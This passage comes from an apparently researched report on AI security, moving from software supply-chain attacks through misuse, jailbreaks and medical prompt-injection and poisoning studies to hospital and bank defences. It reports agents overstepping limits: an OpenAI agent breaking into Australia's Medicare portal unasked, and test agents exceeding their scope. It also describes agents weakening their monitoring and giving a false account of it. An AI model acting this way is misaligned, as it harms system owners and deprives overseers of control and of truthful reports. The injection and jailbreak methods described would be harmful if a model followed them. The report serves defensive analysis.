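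PyPI's figures are probably the best, since PyPI carried out the quarantine and its figures are consistent with each other. Downloading all 119,000 copies in 46 minutes would mean almost 2,600 downloads a minute, well above the roughly 1,700 a minute that LiteLLM normally gets across all its versions, so FutureSearch's count seems to cover only the early part of the attack. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) combines the two accounts, giving nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours. None of these counts measures the number of victims, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day.

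Help Net Security also attributes the attack to a bot that needed no human direction after launch. That claim needs better evidence, because PyPI, Dholakia and Jaff mention no such bot, and Datadog Security Labs describes the attack as part of a campaign called TeamPCP that had already hit several other software projects.

LiteLLM replaced its passwords, paused new releases and brought in Google's Mandiant security team to investigate. On 30 March it released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt system that keeps the build steps separate. Removing the package doesn't cancel a stolen password, so LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either compromised version to replace every secret on the machine. On 27 March, the same campaign reached Telnyx, a telephone software package, which was exposed for 3 hours 42 minutes.

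### Pinning, signing and review

The LiteLLM attack did not depend on how language models work, and the same campaign succeeded against telephone software. The defences are also ordinary software security measures, such as pinning, which means specifying the exact version of a package to install. A lock file adds a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents, so the installer can reject a package that someone has changed. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, pinned its components, and its users were not affected. But FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM (88%) would have accepted a malicious version.

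Pinning protects a firm only until it updates. PyPI also recommends waiting, perhaps three days, before installing any new release, which would have been long enough to avoid the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and Telnyx. The delay works only if someone else finds the malware in that time, and it should not apply to urgent security fixes.

Signing lets users check who released a file. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, and both LiteLLM and Telnyx have adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing passwords with short-lived ones and ties each release to an approved build process. FutureSearch believes this would have prevented the attack. It would have made a stolen password much less useful, but an attacker who controls the build process can still publish malware with a valid signature, so LiteLLM also had to separate its scanner from its publishing system.

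Developers can also sign model files. A signature shows that nobody has altered the model since its release, but a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned web text would still pass the check. Ordinary software security helps much less with such backdoors, because an expert can read a suspicious program line by line but nobody can yet read billions of parameters that way.

An agent's tool consists of code and a written description, which the model reads to learn when to use the tool. The description enters the model's context when the agent loads it, so an injection in the description can reach the model even if the agent never uses the tool. The same applies to skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular task, sometimes with code. An attacker must either publish a tool or skill that people choose to install or take over one they already trust. A reviewer should check the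 description for instructions unrelated to the tool's purpose and confirm that the code does only what the description says.

Reviewing an add-on once is not enough, because a later update can make it unsafe. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a tool built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a single line of code that sent data out. A firm that reviewed any of those fifteen would have been right to approve it, but would have stayed safe only if it pinned that version and reviewed the next one before updating.

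## What if the threat is the user, or the agent itself?

Pinning every package and reviewing every update would not protect Maria's firm from a user who wants to do harm, or from an agent that takes a reasonable request too far. Neither threat requires anyone to plant text in the context or tamper with the model.

### Jailbreaks and their victims

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the model's provider (the company that runs it and sells access to it) has forbidden. The method resembles direct prompt injection, but the user usually wants something the model can produce, such as malicious code. An employee who uses direct prompt injection to get the firm's assistant to open the director's email is instead after something the firm holds.

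Sometimes a user's misuse harms the deployer. If a passenger talks an airline's assistant into a refund that the fare rules forbid, the airline loses money, but it has a log of the chat and a good reason to read it. A fraudster who uses a model to write messages in the airline's name harms the passengers who pay him. Usually only the model's provider can see the conversation in which he prepared the messages, while the airline and the passengers' banks cannot.

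Much misuse needs no jailbreak. For example, a request for an affectionate letter to someone on a dating site breaks no rule, and a model cannot detect from it that the user has sent similar letters to forty other people.

### What the providers have caught

Much of the public evidence about misuse comes from threat reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers three cases of scams, including romance scams, as well as four covert influence operations and one case of what it calls virtual targeting. In the accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI says that people who misuse AI typically combine it with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. They may also use different models at different stages, as one Chinese influence operator did. A provider may therefore see only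 part of an operation, and that part may look innocent.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several serious intrusions between December 2025 and August 2026. One spying operation, which Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The spies used agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild any that was detected. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

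Other intruders seem to have been affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They entered an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In one breach of a software company, they began stealing data in bulk within hours of first getting in.

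Anthropic acknowledges that criminals stole data and demanded ransoms before AI, but it believes that they now work faster and need less skill. It also lists prompt injection among the methods of opportunistic criminals, so the small number of recorded incidents doesn't mean that criminals ignore the technique.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

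Google can also see some misuse of other companies' models. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Google's Gemini models and on investigations by Mandiant, its security team, at hacked organisations. That month, Google said it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

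These reports cover only detected misuse, and Anthropic chose notable cases. The reports still show what people can do with models that have safeguards. Only one of Anthropic's cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that case was illicit distillation (training another model on their answers). Anthropic points to the extra safeguards on those models, but Fable 5 went on general sale only in June, so there was little time for criminals to misuse it or for Anthropic to catch them.

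### Refusals, filters, identity checks and monitoring

Refusal training builds the first safeguard into the model. Developers reward the model for declining forbidden requests and for helping with harmless requests that look similar. This stops many people who ask directly, but like training against prompt injection, it isn't guaranteed to work.

The provider can then filter requests and answers with classifiers, which keep running even if a user persuades the main model not to refuse. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* explains that in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology, the system switches from Fable 5 to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A biologist with an innocent question may therefore get a weaker answer rather than none.

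Filters have trouble when good and bad uses begin with the same request. A hospital's security team may want a model to look for flaws in the hospital's network, and an attacker would ask for much the same thing. A provider could reserve this kind of help for customers who prove who they are and why they need it.

An identity check confirms who opened an account, but not who is using it now. During the ShinyHunters thefts, intruders stole a victim's access keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A deployer with special access to a powerful model should guard its keys as carefully as its passwords, because anyone who steals a key may also get the special access.

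Account monitoring covers what a customer does over days or weeks, so it can reveal patterns that don't show in any single request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators learn of an account from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public information. They then review its activity, identify the person behind it if the evidence allows, ban the accounts involved and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Google also disables malicious accounts.

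Monitoring often detects misuse only after some harm has occurred, and a banned user can open another account or move to another company's model. Monitoring also means that a provider's staff may read customers' conversations, so a hospital should find out when they can do so before letting doctors enter patients' details.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. Pliny reported getting useful information from the model about subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and published screenshots and its alleged system prompt.

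Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but the separate classifiers had still worked. After examining the examples, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

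The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. If it means getting a model to answer after it has refused, Pliny probably succeeded. Anthropic counts only attacks that defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. A bank that worries about embarrassing replies from its assistant should care about the broader meaning, even if Anthropic is right about the narrower one.

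The published evidence cannot settle the rest. A screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote an answer. If Fable 5 didn't write some of the answers, the switch to Opus 4.8 may have worked as intended, but only Anthropic could check its records, and it had an obvious interest in the result. Independent specialists would need the full text to judge whether the remaining answers offered more than public sources do, but nobody should publish it if it is dangerous. Even a genuine copy of the system prompt would not show that Pliny had defeated the classifiers, because they run separately.

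Anthropic's review of recent use is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a review can miss the same things the safeguards miss. The public evidence shows that Pliny got past some refusals, but not that Pliny got past the classifiers.

### Models that nobody supervises

Filters, identity checks and account monitoring all depend on the provider running the model. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where there is no account to ban and filters run only if the user installs them. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can fine-tune it to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall the model once people have copies. Anthropic notes that software for automating attacks with agents is also publicly available.

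This makes the providers' figures harder to interpret. If providers ban fewer accounts next year, criminals may have given up on AI, or they may have moved to models that nobody monitors. Banks and hospitals therefore need defences that work whichever model a criminal uses, such as fixing known flaws quickly and calling a supplier on a number already on file before changing its payment details.

### The Medicare portal breach

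An agent can also break into a system without being asked to. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with overall figures for health spending and drug subsidies. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.) It found a flaw there that let it run commands on the server without logging in, and it retrieved both public and non-public data.

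OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the agent also interacted with websites of Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

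| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
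| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Most accounts date the breach to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States. OpenAI notified the government 84 days after that date. It didn't know about the breach for up to 55 of those days, and it knew for at least 29 without telling anyone in the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

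Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called its method of notification unacceptable. His deputy, Richard Marles, was less worried about the data, which he described as not particularly sensitive. The government has since made it public. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Marles comparing the portal's security to a fence that was not "particularly high". His concern was that the agent had got past the portal's security without being asked. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

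OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". It later apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks and that they did not suit a case like this one. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one website.

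The review recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty to report. For now, a government or hospital that an agent breaks into could still wait just as long to hear about it.

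### Was it the agent or the people around it?

Netragard's *OpenAI’s Australian Medicare Breach* (2026) rejects the idea that the agent went rogue. Netragard, which sells security testing, blames weak security at the portal and a "sloppy harness" at OpenAI, meaning the software and settings around the model. The National (2026) reports a similar objection from Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, about coverage of an earlier breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests in July. She complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models, "not what OpenAI just did".

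Much of the evidence supports them. Marles conceded that the fence was low, and OpenAI chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards where it could reach real websites. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in the Hugging Face incident also ran without the safeguards of its released products. Braddish describes a similar case at Anthropic in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*, in which Claude entered three organisations' systems after someone mistakenly gave it internet access.

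Weak security explains how the agent got in, but not why a search for spending figures turned into a break-in. The Medicare agent had a research task, whereas in a July test the UK AI Security Institute told agents to break into three simulated environments and listed several other systems as off limits. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT‑5.6 Sol.

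Calling the agent rogue can distract from OpenAI's responsibility for running it, as Gebru fears. But blaming only the test conditions would also be a mistake, because deployers might then assume that an agent given a harmless task will use only harmless methods.

It is much harder to say how likely this is with a finished product. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of test and training runs. The small number of known cases among so many runs suggests such behaviour is rare, though the review may have missed some. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It classed two as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

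### Why defences against attackers only partly help

Several defences against prompt injection look for an outsider's influence. A filter for planted instructions can't detect a threat that doesn't involve any. Training a model to prioritise the user's request over an outsider's text doesn't help when the agent breaks into a system to fulfil that request. A misuse filter would also have allowed the Medicare task, because asking about public spending is harmless.

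Limits on an agent's access work whatever the cause of its behaviour, but they are hard to set for research on the open web. If OpenAI had allowed the agent to visit only approved websites, the Medicare portal would probably have been among them, because it had the statistics. The agent broke in through the portal's public interface, so OpenAI would have needed to check each request to distinguish a search for figures from an attempt to run instructions on the server. Asking a person to confirm unusual actions could also have helped, if that person understood the request.

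Checking requests one at a time may still miss a break-in that develops gradually. An expert quoted by Scimex, commenting on an earlier incident, argued that developers must evaluate the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because one answer or test score can't reveal the danger.

Monitoring also depends on people acting on the alerts. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board.

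The organisation under attack has less evidence to work with. A thief may reveal themselves by selling the data or demanding a ransom, but the Medicare agent did neither, and Australian security agencies didn't detect the breach before OpenAI reported it. Fixing the flaw in the portal would have kept out both a thief and the agent, so ordinary website security is still a potential victim's best protection.

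Microsoft recommends that deployers treat agents as insiders and is adding controls that grant access one task at a time, SecurityWeek reports. Banks already do something similar when they check the records and limit what a clerk can approve, without assuming that the clerk is a criminal. The comparison holds only if the agent can't alter the checks. SecurityWeek also describes two internal incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one then gave a false answer about it.

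## What are the main threats in health care?

Text planted in a referral letter could make a hospital's assistant leave a drug allergy out of a patient's summary. The same technical weakness could let a paragraph in an advertisement make Maria miss a contract deadline, but errors in health care can injure people, and a patient can't cancel a leaked diagnosis as she would a bank card. Where an attack enters and what it can damage depend on how the hospital or patient uses the system.

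| Use | Where an attack or accident can enter | What is at stake | Worst plausible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to patients | The patient's browser, or web pages the model retrieves | The patient's health and her chat history | She takes a drug that seriously harms her or her unborn child |
| Note-taking | Meeting invitations, imported notes and referral letters | Private conversations and the accuracy of the record | Diagnoses reach strangers, or a false entry guides later treatment |
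| Image reading | Scans from outside clinics, or the software that sends them to the model | The diagnosis | A doctor misses a cancer |
| Agents in records and billing | Any document the agent reads, or a stolen password | Records, prescriptions and payments | An altered prescription harms a patient, or millions of records leak |

AI agents could do the widest range of damage. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports warnings that an agent with broad access to records, billing and messages could remove information, change passwords or modify doctors' orders. *Securing the Rise of Agentic AI in Healthcare*, by Imprivata, which sells access controls to hospitals, also lists improper insurance claims and diverted payments. These are predictions, not reported incidents.

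*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection through a clinical note or web page as often more pressing than poisoned training data, at least for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents. That seems right, because hospitals receive letters and scans from outside every day, while an attacker who poisons training data may wait a year or more for a model trained on it.

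### The recorder that joined a hospital meeting

The best-documented leak in health care did not involve an attacker. On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital met by video to discuss patients with liver disease, and Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool, recorded the meeting. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), explains how the tool gained access to the meeting.

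1. A physician had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, contrary to hospital policy. When he left the hospital in June 2023, the organiser did not remove him from the invitation.
2. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The tool could read his personal calendar, which still contained the link to the meeting.
3. The tool used the link to join the meeting and recorded it without notice.
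4. Afterwards it automatically emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to a list of 65 people.

The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. The hospital discovered the recording only when the email arrived. It told everyone on the list to delete the message, and 53 people confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 had apparently left the hospital. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't reply. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have contacted Otter.ai directly.

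The hospital has since blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its own network, but this probably would not have stopped a former employee's recorder from joining from outside. Two of the commissioner's recommendations deal more directly with the cause: a virtual lobby, where the host has to admit each participant, and an audit of how the hospital withdraws access, including calendar invitations, when people leave.

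Anyone with the old link could have listened to the meeting, so the access problem was ordinary. The AI tool made the consequences worse by joining without anyone deciding it should, writing everything down and sending the result to the whole list.

In another real incident, OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. This also involved no human attacker, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. There seems to be no public case of a patient injured by prompt injection or a poisoned model, but such a case could be hard to recognise because a wrong summary or missed tumour looks like an ordinary medical error.

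### How common are unapproved tools?

In 2026 Imprivata commissioned a survey of 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Pennic (2026) reports in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* that 72% said their organisation deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". Agents were already in regular use at 28% of the organisations, and another 44% were testing them.

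The 72% could include both a hospital where one doctor once installed a transcription app and a hospital with dozens of unapproved agents. The figure also doesn't show that any patient's data leaked. Imprivata has an interest in the result because it sells a product for managing AI agents' identities, although a separate research firm, Vanson Bourne, carried out the survey.

Many of the leaders seem confident in controls they have not yet built. Pennic reports that 86% were confident they could control what agents do, but only 17% thought their current systems for managing identities and access were sufficient without changes. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) adds that 37% described their way of giving agents identities and permissions as ad hoc or unapproved.

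In another survey, Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software to clinicians, found that 40% of health care professionals and administrators had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 70% of 151 leaders had found an AI-built tool that handled patient data without the IT department's knowledge. The percentages aren't comparable because the questions differed, but all three surveys suggest that hospitals can't protect patient data just by securing the tools they have approved.

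### Dangerous advice from a chatbot

Most of the evidence on deliberate attacks comes from experiments. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether injected text could make chatbots recommend unsafe treatments.

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea, and turned each into a six-turn conversation. In the attacked conversations, a program added instructions to the patient's message at the third turn. Some used the patient's details to promote red ginseng or an opioid. Others cited invented studies and guidelines in support of drugs such as thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. The researchers checked again at the sixth turn, after the patient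 had asked about safety.

They ran each scenario three times on three small, inexpensive models, with and without the attack. That made 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

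Without an attack, the models gave the unsafe advice at turn 4 in 4 of 108 conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide. The paper reports 33 successes out of 36 in the most harmful category and 42 out of 45 in the next category down. It seems to have swapped these results, because the five scenarios it lists in the most harmful category would make 45 conversations. Both rates are above 90%, so a swap would make little difference.

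In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined attack on three of the leading models of the time, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five runs against GPT-5, all five against Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the attack. With only five runs per model, these success rates are imprecise. An attack with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

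This second test simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, that changes her message before it reaches the model. Training a model to rank instructions by source does little to prevent this, because the added text arrives as part of the user's own message. But an attacker who controls the browser could probably also change the answer on her screen without manipulating the model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models would accept false medical claims than that they let such an attacker do much he couldn't do already.

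Planting the same claims in a web page or patient record would be more worrying, because the attacker wouldn't need access to the patient's computer, but Lee and colleagues did not test this route. *MPIB* (2026), a collection of 9,697 medical test cases, covers both direct attacks and injection through retrieved documents, so developers can now test systems against both.

All six models that Lee and colleagues tested are now old. Newer models resist prompt injection much better in general tests, and attacks on one simulated health portal rarely succeeded. But a model that usually ignores a stranger's command to send an email can still be misled by an invented guideline. Only repeating the medical test on current models could show whether they are.

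### Hidden text in medical images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Nature Communications, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues made 594 attacks on models that read both text and images. They used 18 images from patients with confirmed cancer, with three each of CT scans, MRI scans, ultrasound scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and tissue slides.

The researchers asked each model to describe the image and say whether anything was wrong. They then added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the written request, in the image itself or in another image shown just before. When the instruction was in an image, its text was large and clear, low in contrast or very small. People could easily overlook the low-contrast and very small text.

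| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate is lower than the share of cancers missed because it excludes cancers the model would have missed without an attack. Attacks worked on every type of image for which the paper gives an average success rate, from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for tissue slides.

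Making the text hard to see did little to protect GPT-4o or Reka Core. With low-contrast text, however, Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers, down from 69%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33%, down from 58%, perhaps because these models couldn't read the faint letters either. If so, a newer model that is better at reading faint text could be easier to attack this way, unless its developer has also trained it to ignore instructions in images.

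Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences. They told the model to behave ethically, added a second copy of the model to look for malicious content, and combined the two. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instructions lowered the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy's failure suggests that a hospital gains little by having a model check another copy of itself, since both are vulnerable to the same text.

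An attacker could alter an image before it reached the hospital. Outside clinics often supply scans on unprotected discs or through servers whose security varies. An attacker could also get in through software that sends images to the model's provider.

Unlike a radiologist, each model saw one image rather than a full series. Even without an attack, each missed between 17% and 41% of cancers that the researchers had chosen because they were easy to see, so no hospital should have relied on these 2024 models for a diagnosis. The study doesn't cover later models, so its attack success rates may be badly out of date, but checking scans from outside for text still seems a sensible precaution.

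### Misinformation in the training data

A third experiment, by Alber and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2025), simulated a data poisoning attack. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the research, the team replaced a very small part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with medical misinformation written by AI.

A model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when misinformation made up 0.001% of its training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that one such attack used one million tokens of vaccine misinformation out of 100 billion training tokens. That is about a thousand articles of a thousand tokens each, which one person could easily write with a language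 model.

In the experiment, the team altered a training dataset and studied models trained on it. They did not poison GPT-4 or LLaMA 2, though NYU Langone's summary mentions both. The experiment is therefore not evidence that any commercial medical model contains planted misinformation. The team also did not have to get text past a commercial developer's filters.

The team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but roughly one in five of its warnings was false. The checker needs only the model's answers, so a hospital could use it even if it can't inspect the model's training data. It would be less useful for new treatments that aren't yet in the database.

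Hospitals may also increase the risk of tampering when they try to protect privacy. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that privacy rules often lead hospitals to run open models on their own computers. This keeps patient data on site, but somebody may have altered the model before the hospital downloaded it. The researchers recommend that developers document where a model came from and how they changed it, and that hospital IT staff verify this before the hospital uses the model.

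### Can doctors catch the mistakes?

Clinician review is the traditional safeguard in health care. Goh and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts discharge instructions and prepares changes to a patient's medicines, but can't update the medication list until a clinician approves. If a planted instruction changes a dose, the clinician has a chance to notice before the patient takes it.

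How well human review works depends on what the reviewer can compare the answer with. A radiologist has the scan, and a doctor checking a note remembers the consultation. But someone who asks for a summary of 300 pages of old records usually hasn't read them, and could easily miss an allergy that the model left out. When a patient asks a chatbot for advice at home, no one reviews the answer.

Review also takes time, which is often what the hospital hoped to save. Suppose a note-taking tool saves a doctor five minutes per patient, but checking the note properly takes four. A proper check leaves her only one minute saved per patient, so with 25 patients in a day she will be tempted to skim.

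Clusmann and colleagues recommend that experts check critical decisions, but they also describe health care staff as "stressed, overworked". They did not test how many of the altered answers a doctor would have caught, and Lee and colleagues' experiment included no clinicians. The closest evidence is from coding, where Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on. Doctors know their subject and have more at stake, so they may do better, but they probably also become less careful with repetition. Hospitals should require staff to approve a few important actions, such as changing a prescription, and give them enough time to check each one.

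### What the privacy laws cover

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to most health care providers, to insurers and to contractors that handle patient data for them. Its Privacy Rule governs who may use or receive the data. A hospital normally needs a contract called a business associate agreement before an outside AI company can process patient records for it, but no such contract is in place when a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a free chatbot.

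The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued changes to the Privacy Rule in November 2026, almost six years after proposing them, as *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reports. Patients will be able to get their records within 15 days and have them sent free to a personal health app, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). The official responsible for enforcing the rule says in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) that she is "convinced" it will improve data sharing and care coordination.

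It could also send more records to places that HIPAA doesn't protect. The law generally doesn't cover an app that a patient chooses herself and that isn't run on behalf of her hospital or insurer. If the app passes her records to a language model, she relies mainly on the app's terms and general consumer law for protection.

HIPAA's Security Rule sets requirements for protecting electronic records. HHS proposed stricter requirements for encryption and passwords in January 2025, but the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) says the final version is no longer on the department's current agenda and is delayed until at least July 2027. Until then, the existing rule stays in force. The association, which represents makers of health record software, objects that the proposal refers to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

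In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. An organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Ontario hospital, which is subject to different law, reported its breach 85 days after the meeting.

### What the device rules cover

Privacy laws do little to prevent a chatbot from giving a pregnant woman dangerous advice if it reveals nothing about her. Medical device rules can cover that harm, but only if the software counts as a device, which depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it. A cancer-detection program is likely to qualify, but a general chatbot may not, even if people ask it about their health.

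Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, and a list of the device's software. EU device law also requires protection against unauthorised access. These measures help with a compromised software package or a stolen password, but they were not written to address planted instructions.

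Lee and colleagues criticise American and European rules for concentrating on bias and normal operation without requiring anyone to test a medical model by attacking it before it goes on sale. The criticism may become less accurate for Europe, because the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to take appropriate measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Those duties don't yet apply to medical devices, and a general duty to resist attacks is weaker than a required test with published results.

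### Access that expires

A hospital can limit what an agent does without waiting for new rules. Imprivata (2026) cites advice from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, that every agent should have its own identity with documented abilities and limits. If an agent uses a doctor's account, the log can't show which of them changed a prescription.

Many systems give software a password or key that works until somebody cancels it. With time-limited credentials, the agent has to request access for each task. An agent preparing one patient's discharge, for example, might get a token (a temporary digital pass) that opens only her record and expires after ten minutes. HIT Consultant describes an Imprivata product that uses such short-lived tokens so that the agent never stores a permanent password. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and Imprivata executive, told Bettelheim that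 hospitals should build a "moat of credentials" around their agents.

A stolen credential is much less useful if it expires quickly. The intruders who used a victim's AI access key for about three weeks could have done much less with one that lasted ten minutes. Expiry does not help if the agent reads a planted instruction while its access is still valid. The agent could then alter the record it is working on, though it couldn't open other patients' records, so a hospital would still need a clinician to approve the change. Tokens could also fail when a record is urgently needed, so hospitals need an emergency way for staff to reach records that agents cannot use.

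## What are the main threats in finance?

Unlike a wrong dose in a hospital, a wrong payment can often be stopped or refunded. But thieves have more reason to attack a bank than a hospital, because a successful attack can get them money directly. What they can take depends on how the bank or its customers use the AI system.

| Use | Where an attack or accident can enter | What is at stake | Worst plausible consequence |
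|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in a banking app | Payment descriptions, messages and uploaded documents | Account details and the customer's trust in the app | Customers give a thief their login details |
| Agent that pays or trades | Invoices, web pages and market news | All the money the agent can move | The agent empties an account before anyone notices |
| Staff tools | Documents from customers, or an employee's hijacked computer | Customer records and internal systems | Thieves reach the systems that release payments |
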